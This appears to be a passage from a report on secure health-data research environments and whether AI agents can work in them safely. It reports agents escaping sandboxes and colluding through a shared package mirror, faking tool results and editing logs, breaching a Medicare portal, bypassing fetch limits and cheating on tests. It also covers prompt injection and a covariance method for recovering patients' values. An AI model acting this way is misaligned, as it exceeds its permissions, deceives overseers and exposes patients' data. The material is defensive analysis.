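Import checks keep out harmful code, as well as outside data that could help someone identify people in the records. Among 19 services in the interviews by Kavianpour and colleagues, 12 let researchers bring in both code and data, three allowed only code, two allowed only data, and one allowed neither. Staff typically checked files by hand, with help from virus scanners, programs that analyse code without running it, and trial runs in a sandbox. Some services relied mainly on their researchers' training. Manual checks are slow when researchers have to resubmit code after each small change. An agent may change its code every minute, so it would have to write and test the code inside the environment.

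*The challenges of replication* (Williams, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes repeating a COVID-19 study in a second English environment and how its rules differed from those of the first. The original study used Greater Manchester's records, which cover 2.9 million people. Another analyst had to check results before export, but the service relied on training rather than a technical barrier to stop researchers from skipping the check. NHS England, whose records cover 57 million people, had an independent team check outputs. Neither service enforced import checks at the time, so researchers could copy scripts and short reference lists straight in.

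| Service | Bringing files in | Taking results out |
|---|---|---|
| ERICA | A "Project Controller" approves each file | The same person approves each file, and the system holds it until then |
| Greater Manchester, at the time of the study | No enforced check | Another analyst checks, with no technical barrier; the next version will have one |
| NHS England | No enforced check at the time; now checks files up to 1 MB and handles larger ones by special request | An independent team checks |
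| TRACE, for researchers using the sealed desktop | The system delivers the approved extract automatically | The data's owner reviews results by hand |

ERICA's barrier is firmer than Greater Manchester's was, but its reviewer may be less independent than NHS England's. The lead researcher usually appoints the Project Controller and may also take the role, so the person who approves an export may also want to publish it. Greater Manchester's old arrangement would be most like telling an agent not to export anything unchecked, with nothing to stop it from doing so.

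UK LLC, a British service that links long-running population studies to official records, has a May 2026 policy that lets researchers use AI methods inside its environment but bars them from bringing in any pre-trained or partly trained models, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or related training materials. They also may not take models out. UK LLC cites risks it does not yet understand well and possible public concern about security, disclosure and bias. It expects to relax the rule in time. Operators who spoke to Kavianpour and colleagues worried more specifically that an imported model might already contain sensitive data, which would be very hard to find among its weights.

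The ban effectively keeps out today's agents, because an agent needs a large pre-trained model and a research project could hardly train one from scratch inside the environment. Running the model elsewhere would mean sending records to it, which a closed environment exists to prevent. ERICA's developers are more open to generative AI and say they can quickly add Amazon's tools for it to a project space. An operator using these tools might not have to send records to another company, but would have to trust Amazon with whatever the model reads.

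### Logs and stricter tiers

Logs help staff trace a leak and may deter people who know they could be caught, but they do not block anything. ERICA logs administrators' actions in a form that even the administrators cannot alter, and it keeps a copy of every file that enters or leaves. Kavianpour and colleagues found that logging varied widely among other services. One service recorded sessions and could monitor keystrokes, while poor audit trails elsewhere made it impossible to see what researchers had done.

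ERICA's developers assume that authorised researchers are honest, because very few researchers are known to have stolen data, the logs make detection likely, and being caught could end a career. They still plan for mistakes and stolen passwords, and they treat everyone outside as hostile. The assumption is reasonable for people, though the attempted sales of UK Biobank data weaken it. It is poorly suited to an agent, which has no career to lose. An operator would do better to treat an agent as ERICA treats a stolen account, giving it few permissions and requiring a different account holder to approve exports.

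Some services also have stricter tiers for more sensitive projects. These may let researchers connect only from certain countries or, at the strictest level, only from a particular room on campus, using machines the service manages. Supervising such a room makes it harder to photograph a screen. But a tier helps only if someone has classified the project correctly. ERICA's developers avoid relying on that judgement by treating all data as highly sensitive by default.

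### Protecting data from the machine's owner

An environment that runs on rented computers also depends on the cloud company that owns them. Encryption protects files on a disk or a network, but an ordinary processor needs unencrypted data to work on, so whoever controls the host computer can read that data in memory.

Hardware-protected execution closes much of that gap. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot obtain, and some graphics processors offer similar protection. The customer still needs evidence that the distant machine is protected and running the right software, which remote attestation provides:

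1. The customer sends a fresh random number.
2. The processor returns a signed report that contains the number and a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loaded.
3. The customer checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The random number shows that the report is new.
4. If everything matches, the customer sends the confidential data.

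*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in a platform called Omega. An agent's behaviour depends on its program, its model, any add-ons that adjust the model, and the tools and other agents it works with. Omega combines the fingerprints of all of these into one identity that a customer can check. A protected machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and a host can run only about 500, so Omega puts many agents in one protected machine instead of giving each its own. It uses the processor's privilege levels to keep the agents out of the software that supervises them.

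All this protects the data from the cloud company, but the hardware does not check what an agent releases. If an approved agent writes a patient's name into its answer, the hardware will protect the answer and deliver it intact. Attestation shows which model is running but does not show whether it will behave well. Omega therefore has a separate layer of rules for which data and tools an agent may use and which agents it may contact. A tamper-evident log links each action to its input and the relevant rules.

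In tests, Omega's rules blocked a range of attacks on agents' tools. But the rules depend on someone anticipating what to forbid, and a permitted message can still contain a secret. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and side channels, including many kinds of timing signal, from the threats they consider.

### OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their sandboxes during a test by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit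 that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could get packages from an internal mirror instead of contacting public repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the mirror became the agents' main route to the internet, and they also used it as a message board. Many workloads shared one login to it. Wijk and colleagues add that the mirror's software was not designed to keep users apart, and that an agent allowed to install packages could also leave messages. The missing control was therefore separation between users of the shared mirror. Lampson's transitivity rule forbids this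 situation, although neither report makes the comparison.

OpenAI already did some security testing, but events in the weeks before the attack suggest that it assumed the sandboxes were separate. Agents had been leaving messages in the mirror since May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the mirror to communicate, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. After the mirror failed on 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Its account of those days lists repairs but no test of whether two sandboxes could still exchange a message. By 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the message board or how much it mattered.

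Staff could have left a harmless file from one sandbox and looked for it from another. That would probably have caught the first message boards, but it might have missed the one in July, when the agents used the mirror in a new way. Removing the shared service, as OpenAI eventually did, was a surer fix.

OpenAI's tiers were also too loose. Its network rules varied with the workload, but agents being tested for hacking ability could still reach a service that other workloads used. Research environments set their tiers mainly by how sensitive the data are. Operators of AI agents should also consider the agent's capabilities, even if the files in its sandbox are harmless.

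OpenAI now bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. Tasks that need web pages can use a controlled store of them. High-risk work must also run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation. OpenAI is also developing automated tests in which its own models attack the environment, and a tool for quickly stopping a whole class of evaluations. It is hard to judge from outside whether these measures will work. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation.

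The agents also tried to falsify the record of their work. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained faked tool results, all of them small tests. Agents changed some logs they could reach, but the investigators did not see them alter the original source of the transcripts. Operators who rely on an agent's logs should therefore store them where the agent cannot write to them.

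### Agents on live websites

An environment may also be open when its operator thinks it is closed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between Anthropic, another AI developer, and a testing partner that left a cybersecurity evaluation connected to the internet. Anthropic's report, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, says the instructions to its model, Claude, described a simulation without internet access. Several models then attacked real systems. Anthropic had assumed that the network was blocked, which is the most basic control in a safe setting. Trying to open an outside website from inside the sandbox before the test would have exposed the error.

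Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later search through transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, the company found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It found configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The search relied on automated monitors, which could have missed some cases. Anthropic has also built a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's alert in June also reached people, but the run continued.

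Other agents had access to live websites for their work. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent retrieved non-public data and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records.

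A list of approved websites would probably not have prevented this, because a portal of medical statistics is an obvious site to approve for research on medical spending. The agent needed to read what the portal published but did not need to send arbitrary requests to its server. Stored copies of the public pages would have been safer, though the agent could not have used them to request new tables. The agent also needed to be monitored as it worked. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, and an alert at that point might have stopped it. OpenAI discovered the breach in a retrospective review, by 12 August, and emailed the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the breach. Separation between workspaces played no known part, since the reported breach involved a single agent.

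Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious cases on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said that the real-world impact was minimal. In the cases involving the fetching tool, a setting control existed but was too weak. A setting that let Claude read pages without submitting anything would have prevented the mistake with the form. None of the four kinds of case involved communication between workspaces, so they provide little evidence about whether Anthropic's workspaces are separate.

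Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This brings the evaluations closer to a secure research environment, and many of them can probably use stored pages instead. But Anthropic's October cases also came from Claude's use within the company, where staff may need an agent that can work on live websites. For that work, an operator has to leave the network partly open and check the agent's actions on outside systems before they take effect.

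## Running code on data the analyst cannot see

A closed environment restricts where records can go, but the analyst can still read them. Some services prevent that as well. The analyst writes code using made-up records, as in one of the arrangements that Bailie and Gong rated. The service then runs the code on the real records and returns only certain results.

An AI agent that has read a patient's diagnosis may unintentionally leak it by repeating it in its notes, in a code comment or in a message to another agent. Withholding the diagnosis from the agent prevents this, but the agent can still write a program that puts the diagnosis into the results. The protection therefore depends on which programs the service will run and what it sends back.

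### OpenSAFELY

A team at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY during the COVID-19 pandemic. It runs inside the data centres of two companies that supply record systems to English family doctors. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenSAFELY* that the platform covers more than 99% of England's population.

A researcher first writes a query that defines the patients and variables the study needs. OpenSAFELY's software then generates dummy data, which have the right columns and kinds of values but are not derived from any real patient's records. The researcher writes the analysis in R, Python or Stata, tests it on the dummy data and sends it to GitHub. OpenSAFELY runs it on the real records and keeps a public log of each job. Researchers may keep their code private while they develop it, but they must publish it with their results or within 12 months of running it on real data,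 whichever comes first.

OpenSAFELY's *Security* page describes four levels of access. The first two hold doctors' records and linked data such as hospital admissions, and the third holds each study's dataset, with one row per patient. Only a few platform staff and employees of the record companies can open the study datasets. Researchers can open the fourth level, which holds summary results and the log files that their scripts produce. They view these on a remote desktop and must ask to take anything out. The Bennett Institute (2025), which runs OpenSAFELY, says the platform's airlock restricts very large files and certain file types, and at least two trained people check each release.

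Writing scripts on dummy data also guards against leaks like UK Biobank's on GitHub, because the scripts contain no patient records. Nab and colleagues found that all 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers listed on PubMed in January 2024 had shared their code.

To adapt this arrangement for an agent, the service would have to check logs and summary results before showing them to the agent, or run the agent's model inside the environment. Researchers see their logs and results unchecked, which is reasonable while they are reading inside the environment. But whatever an agent reads may go straight to a model on an outside server, as with the remote desktop. This is an inference, since OpenSAFELY designed its levels for people.

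### DataSHIELD

DataSHIELD, a project that began in 2009, restricts the code as well. It lets researchers analyse data from several hospitals or studies without moving the records to one place. The analyst's computer sends a command to a server at each site, each server calculates a summary from its own records, and the analyst's computer combines the summaries (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025, *DataSHIELD*). For many regression models, the result is mathematically the same as it would be with pooled records.

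The analyst can send only calls to a fixed set of functions, not ordinary R code. A program on the server rejects any other command and any text containing forbidden characters. Some functions create a new variable on the server and return only a status message. Others return a statistic if it passes automatic checks. No function prints a record, and regressions do not return the gap between each person's actual and predicted value, because that could reveal the person's data. The functions' developers must also keep data out of error messages.

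By default, DataSHIELD withholds a table if any non-empty cell counts fewer than three people. It also blocks subsets with fewer than three rows and regressions with more unknowns than about a third of the number of records. Each site sets its own limits, which analysts can see but not change. Avraam and colleagues still recommend that a person check results before publication.

DataSHIELD would suit an agent better than OpenSAFELY when the task needs many quick, standard calculations, because the agent gets its answers in real time. But the agent could use only the statistical methods that DataSHIELD allows.

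### The Czech synthetic database

*Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows* (Komenda, Klimeš and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that opened in the Czech Republic in May 2025. Researchers write database queries against a synthetic copy of national health registries and submit them to the state health statistics institute. Its staff run the queries on the real registries, review the results, and suppress or combine groups of fewer than ten people.

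By late July 2026 the service had received 199 requests and delivered data for 173 of them. Requests took an average of 15.6 working days. Komenda and colleagues reported no privacy incidents.

The institute produces the synthetic copy using rules written for each registry, without machine learning. The rows are artificial, but some of the numbers in them are real. For a measurement such as weight, the institute usually discards the lowest and highest 5% of values and draws at random from the rest. A real weight in an artificial row reveals little about any patient, but the copy is more closely tied to patient data than OpenSAFELY's dummy data is.

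The institute's final release is a bigger concern. Some researchers receive summary tables, but others receive a de-identified dataset with one row per patient or treatment. For a study of dialysis, the released columns included the month of treatment, the procedures and drugs, and the month and cause of death. So the service hides the records while researchers write their code but may then send them an edited version, and an agent that received such a file would be working directly with patients' data. The absence of reported incidents is weak reassurance, because the institute may not find out what happens to a file after it leaves.

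### Whether tested code will run

Synthetic data range from rows that only have the right format to rows that reproduce detailed patterns in the original data. More realistic data are more useful for analysis but can reveal more about real people. *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* (2025) recommends checking even simple synthetic data for disclosure before release, and labelling them clearly so that nobody mistakes them for leaked real data. Van Kesteren (2024), in *To democratize research with sensitive data*, argues that a simple public version is enough for inspecting the columns and writing scripts.

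Debugging is harder without the real data, a problem Banerjee and Bishop (2022) describe for DataSHIELD in *dsSynthetic*. The published accounts of these services do not report how often code that works on artificial data fails on the real records. The Czech team checked that a set of test queries ran on both kinds of data, but gave no failure rate for the queries users submitted.

The nearest evidence comes from Simulacrum, a synthetic version of England's cancer registry. *Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research* (Kafatos, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 projects whose teams wrote code on Simulacrum and had registry analysts run it on the real data. Twelve needed only one session and one release of results. The other six needed two or three because of coding errors or changes to the analysis or the look of the results.

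That is encouraging, but fewer than two-thirds of the scripts may have worked first time. Sessions took about five hours per project, and experts reviewed the results as they came in, so a project with a single session may still have run into errors. Simulacrum also imitates many of the real registry's statistical patterns, which OpenSAFELY's dummy data do not, and specialists in the registry wrote most of the code.

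Scripts that work on fictional data can fail on real records, which contain mistakes that nobody thought to invent. *A Web-Based Registry Framework Linking Transfusion Practice to Long-Term Patient Outcomes* (2026) describes a team that had this problem when it used Claude Opus 4.5 to write its analysis scripts. The team entered eight fictional patients by hand and had Claude expand them to 100, with deliberate flaws such as missing values and wrong units. Whenever a script failed on the real data, a person found the cause and added a similar flaw to the fictional data, and Claude revised the script, until all the scripts ran. Because a person investigated each failure, no AI system received real patients' data.

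### An agent's task without the records

*Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) proposes giving a language model only a description of a dataset and having it write a program that runs next to the data. The paper compares this to research environments, with the description taking the place of OpenSAFELY's dummy data and the software that controls what the model gets back taking the place of output checking.

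A demonstration of this approach used 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife, stored in a 1.2-megabyte table. The model received a description of the table, about 4 kilobytes long, and wrote a short program to rank species by the damage they caused. The program ran on the user's machine, and the user saw the ranking but the model did not. The user can keep the program and run it on next year's reports without the model.

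Even so, the description contained real data from the table: the highest repair cost ($7,043,545) and some sample values. In a medical dataset, an age range would reveal the age of the oldest patient. An operator can round the limits and use invented sample values, but the model then has less information about the data.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether asthma patients who switched to a new inhaler were admitted less often. It gives the task to an agent whose model runs on an outside company's server.

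| Step | What happens at the hospital | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Staff list the columns and permitted codes and generate 200 fictional patients | The list and the fictional patients |
| Writing | Nothing runs on real records | Its own code, with full results and errors from the fictional patients |
| First real run | The script stops at an admission date that someone typed as "March, see HIV clinic letter" | "Date conversion failed, line 42, admission date" |
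| Repair | Staff add a badly typed date to the fictional data | The new fictional date |
| Second real run | The script produces a table, which staff check | "Run finished" |
| Release | Staff approve the table | 8% of 5,150 patients who switched were admitted, against 10% of 5,300 who did not |

The original error message would probably have quoted the mistyped date, and the agent would have learned something about a real patient's health. Filtering the message prevents that but leaves the agent unsure whether the problem affects one patient or a thousand. If the agent fixes the script by dropping every unreadable date, it could bias the result without anyone noticing. The hospital could return a rounded count of affected rows, which would help the agent but would also reveal a little more information.

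Speed is another difficulty. If each real run took as long as an average Czech request, 20 runs would take 312 working days. An agent needs quick automatic feedback to be much use, and the hospital would be under pressure to make that feedback more detailed. Pawlak and colleagues' software automatically returns syntax errors and by default allows one retry. It returns logs and samples of results only if the operator chooses to, and does not yet redact them.

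This mode does not work for tasks that require the agent to read text, such as summarising doctors' letters or judging the tone of a complaint. For those, Pawlak and colleagues suggest running a local model on the fields that need to be read.

### Recovering records from permitted answers

An agent can write a script that leaks data even when error messages are filtered. For example, the agent could make the script crash if a particular patient's body mass index (BMI) is above 37.5. Whether the run finishes then reveals one bit. Nine such runs, each halving the range, would find a BMI between 15 and 60 to one decimal place. This would work even if the staff returned only "finished" or "failed". A human or AI reviewer might notice a deliberate crash in a short script but could easily miss one in a long program.

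DataSHIELD's fixed functions rule out a script like that, but an analyst can still combine several permitted answers to work out one patient's data. Suppose 20 patients have an average BMI of 30, and the same group without one of them averages 29.5. The totals are 600 and 560.5, so the missing patient's BMI is 39.5. Both groups are far above DataSHIELD's minimum size of three.

Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, found a way to recover a whole column. It uses covariance, a common measure of how two lists of numbers vary together. Let *x* be the hidden BMIs of *n* patients, and let *y* be a list of *n* numbers that the attacker has made up and placed on the server. Their covariance is

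Cov(*x*, *y*) = (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*y*ₙ − *n* × mean(*x*) × mean(*y*)) / (*n* − 1)

The attacker knows every *y*, and DataSHIELD supplies the covariance and the mean of *x*, so each made-up list gives one equation in which only the individual BMIs are unknown. With *n* such lists, none of which is a combination of the others, the attacker can solve the *n* equations for every patient's BMI.

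The easiest list would have a one for a single patient and zeros for everyone else, since the sum would be that patient's BMI. DataSHIELD blocked such lists by requiring each value of a two-valued variable to appear at least three times. Huth and colleagues instead used lists of random numbers, which passed the checks, and recovered 250 BMIs in a practice dataset with errors no larger than two trillionths.

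Adding random noise to the answers does not stop the attack if the attacker can repeat the queries and average out the noise. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect the answers, stopped it by limiting the number of queries. But under the limits Huth and colleagues tested, calculating a single covariance used up the whole query allowance, so honest analysts could not do ordinary work.

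The more practical fix was to stop analysts from placing known numbers on the server. Huth and colleagues worked with DataSHIELD's developers to identify the risky functions, and Avraam and colleagues list a default setting that now blocks them. However, that default still lets analysts use other functions to compare groups differing by one person. A stricter setting blocks both kinds of function but also removes many ordinary tools for sorting, combining and recoding data.

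Services that accept free-form code are harder to secure. Huth and colleagues showed that, on several platforms for training models across separate datasets, an attacker could hide the same calculation in a submitted regression model. The attacker writes a made-up list into the code, and the model's coefficient then reveals the covariance. These platforms rely on someone reviewing the code first, but the attack would look like a fairly ordinary regression.

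*Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* (2026) acknowledges that an authorised user could recover some individual data, but reports no known case of anyone attacking DataSHIELD this way. It adds that operators could identify the user from the logs and suspend them. That may be enough to deter researchers, who have little to gain from learning one patient's BMI. An agent might use such a method even with no interest in the patients. If someone asked it for a chart that needed individual values and DataSHIELD refused, it might look for another way to get them, much as Claude worked around limits on its web-fetching tool. Operators should therefore be able to stop an agent partway through sending hundreds of covariance requests. DataSHIELD's developers are working on this kind of monitoring.

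### Running the model next to the data

A hospital can instead let the agent read the records and run the model inside its own systems. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether models small enough to run this way perform well enough. They chose eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, looking for ones that would fit on consumer hardware.

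The agents prepared data, for example by combining answers from several survey years into one variable. Nixon and colleagues took 20 tasks, covering 102 variables, from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England since they were about 14. Each agent received the survey files, descriptions of their variables and detailed instructions. It wrote R code, ran it and corrected it without human help. Each model tried every task three times.

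The study compared the resulting data cell by cell with a version that experienced researchers had prepared. A categorical variable counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched, while numerical variables had to match almost exactly.

| Model | Variables produced and correct | Tasks with every variable correct | Average share of each task correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.9% | 75.0% | 87.9% |
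| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.7% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.8% | 60.0% | 81.0% |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 74.2% | 60.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 73.9% | 61.7% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.1% | 53.3% | 68.4% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.6% | 38.3% | 62.0% |

The eighth model, Gemma 4 E4B, produced nothing valid because it could not reliably follow the format for using its tools. No model completed the housing tenure task, whose categories were specific to the survey. With shorter instructions, closer to what a busy researcher might write, the best model produced 96.4% of the variables but got only 63.1% of those right. Many of the mismatches concerned codes for missing answers.

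Some errors were hard to see. Ministral's code ran without warnings but labelled some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. In a later analysis, this error changed the estimated income difference between people in paid work at 19 and everyone else from −£38.64 to £10.60. The data from Gemma 4 31B gave the same results as the human version in all six test regressions. Nixon and colleagues recommend that people review the code, especially code from smaller models.

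These scores suggest that local agents are useful as assistants but not yet reliable enough to prepare data alone. An institution with its own servers could run larger models and would probably get better results. The study did not test the same agents with the records hidden, so its results don't show how much reading the data helped them. It also did not take place inside a secure research environment. One of its authors, Andy Boyd, works at UK LLC, whose current policy would exclude all eight models.

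A local model stops records from going to an outside AI company, but the agent can still copy them into its code, notes and results. The hospital would need to keep those files inside and check whatever leaves. Pawlak and colleagues describe a compromise in which a small local model reads the records and writes a description for a stronger model outside. That description could include a patient's details, so the hospital would have to check it too.

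## Vetting people, and what can be vetted in an agent

A hospital that runs a model next to its records still depends on the agent to use those records properly. Research services likewise depend on their users, because anyone who can analyse a dataset can usually misuse it. They manage the risk by deciding whom to admit and for what purpose ("safe people" and "safe projects" in the Five Safes framework).

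### What accreditation and contracts do

Under "safe people", Bailie and Gong write that a statistical office may consider an applicant's commitment to confidentiality and research ethics, their qualifications, and whether an institution backs them. At ONS, the degree requirement and the course test whether researchers can do the work and recognise a table that could disclose confidential information. The signed declaration and public register identify who is responsible for what happens afterwards.

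A contract with the researcher's university or hospital gives the service a second party to hold responsible. It also gives the institution a reason to watch its own staff, since one person's breach can end access for everyone there. Penalties usually start with a suspended account and rise to a ban on the whole institution. Some breaches are crimes. Unlawfully disclosing personal information from official statistics, for example, can lead to two years in prison under the UK's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007.

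"Safe projects" concerns what the researcher wants the data for. Bailie and Gong note that the law reserves some sensitive data for independent scientific research, and that offices often look for a clear public benefit as well. They call a flow of information "statistical" if the sender intends it to describe a population rather than the particular people in the records. A researcher may therefore read one patient's record while estimating an average, but not out of curiosity about a neighbour. The record is the same in both cases, so an office has to approve the purpose as well as the data.

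### Why researchers break rules

Training helps with honest mistakes, the main cause of past breaches according to Desai and colleagues. It helps much less when people understand a rule but find it inconvenient, so an office may do better to explain the rule or make it easier to follow. Ritchie and colleagues therefore favour treating researchers as partners in security, not suspects. A researcher who understands why small counts are risky will check a table before submitting it, and one who doesn't expect an instant ban is more likely to admit a mistake.

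Partnership offers little protection against someone who sets out to sell data. It also requires the service to know who its partners are, and UK Biobank didn't know this when unregistered people used borrowed accounts.

Many complaints about agents also sound more like carelessness or excess zeal than espionage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 1.4% as misuse of credentials, and a report could have several labels. Nobody verified the reports, and people choose what to complain about, so the reports are poor evidence of how common each fault is.

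### Where an agent differs from a researcher

A course and a test can show that an agent knows the rules, but knowing them may not be enough. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for models that left the scope of a cybersecurity test or took actions its rules prohibited. It had not prompted any of the five models to cheat, but all of them did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions. Either model would probably pass a written test on the rules. Both behaved like the researchers who knew a rule and found it inconvenient.

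When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. An operator who wants the benefits of partnership therefore can't count on the agent to report its own breaches.

An agent has no career to protect, but threats in its instructions may have some effect. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Models were supposed to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness, but some searched the internet for a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed the banned actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

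That is a large drop, but the models received the list and the warning together, so the warning may have added little to the effect of stating the rules clearly. Some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to, but the number of runs works out to one per model for each exercise and set of instructions, so chance could explain some of the increase.

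When a service suspends a researcher, colleagues learn what to avoid, but punishing one agent may teach others to copy what it did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. Operators would be wise to hide rejected work from other agents, though this is an inference from the results. Penalising an individual agent may also fail to deter it. Wijk and colleagues found that in OpenAI's July incident, some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

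Copies of a model also share its faults. Suppose a misleading file has a 1% chance of fooling a user. If 1,000 researchers with different habits open such a file, it will fool about ten of them. With 1,000 copies of one model, the average over many files may be the same, but a file that fools one copy will probably fool many others. Most files will do no harm, but an occasional one will cause hundreds of breaches at once. Random variation in a model's answers reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

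An agent may follow instructions contained in the material it is analysing, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection. If a doctor's letter contained the sentence "send this file to the address below", a researcher would be puzzled, but an agent might send the file. As with a borrowed account, a stranger would then be directing the work under an approved identity.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, included this kind of attack in a public set of safety results launched on 1 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was among the weakest, and attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time.

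Persistent attackers need only a small chance of success on each attempt. Gray Swan's public set of results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, includes a November contest in which people tried to break models' safeguards. Against the most resistant model, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 would be 1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%.

The institution's contract is the part of vetting that carries over most easily to agents. A company that runs an agent can lose its access or pay damages, just as a university can.

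### Whether agents keep to a purpose

Giving an agent a task is a little like approving a project. The task implies which information the agent needs and who else should receive it, but the agent often has to work out those limits. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this in office work such as insurance claims, recruitment and hospital visits. The table shows which facts each tool needs in one of the hospital examples.

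| Fact | Registration | Payment | Prescription | Notification | Handoff to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phone number | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Symptom | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Insurance type | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Last digits of card | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Medication pickup number | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Progress of the case | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

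Of the 35 pairs of facts and tools in the table, 20 are forbidden. If an agent writes the symptom in the payment note and the phone number in the handoff, it has made two of the 20 forbidden disclosures, a rate of 10%. An agent can't improve its overall result by refusing to work, because the benchmark separately scores whether it finished the task and gave each tool the facts it needed.

Hu and colleagues ran nine agents against simulated business systems and recorded everything the tools received. Of the benchmark's 2,150 cases, the researchers invented 1,150 and adapted 1,000 from other tests. On the invented cases, the agents scored between 92.23 and 97.70 out of 100 for completing the work, and between 19.19 and 28.04 on an index of excessive disclosure, where lower is better. The index combines several measures and is hard to interpret alone, but the results for particular tools are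 clearer. Agents took about 51% of the opportunities to disclose forbidden information in tickets (written requests to deal with a problem) and about 35% in handoffs. In both, the agent can summarise the case in its own words, and an agent trying to be helpful will tend to include too much.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests an earlier step, when the agent collects information. All 1,182 cases can be completed without collecting anything unnecessary. For example, an agent that needs two laboratory results can request only those fields or the patient's whole record, which also contains a national identity number and home address. A case counts against the agent if its request returns unnecessary personal data, even if the agent never repeats them.

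All ten models collected unnecessary data, in between 6.77% of cases for the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that completed more tasks generally collected more of it. Zhang and colleagues also added a privacy instruction to the prompts of five models.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cases with unnecessary data | The same with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
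| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.8% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 79.6% | 29.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 36.5% |

The instruction reduced the problem in every model, but 57% to 76% of it remained. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better or worse.

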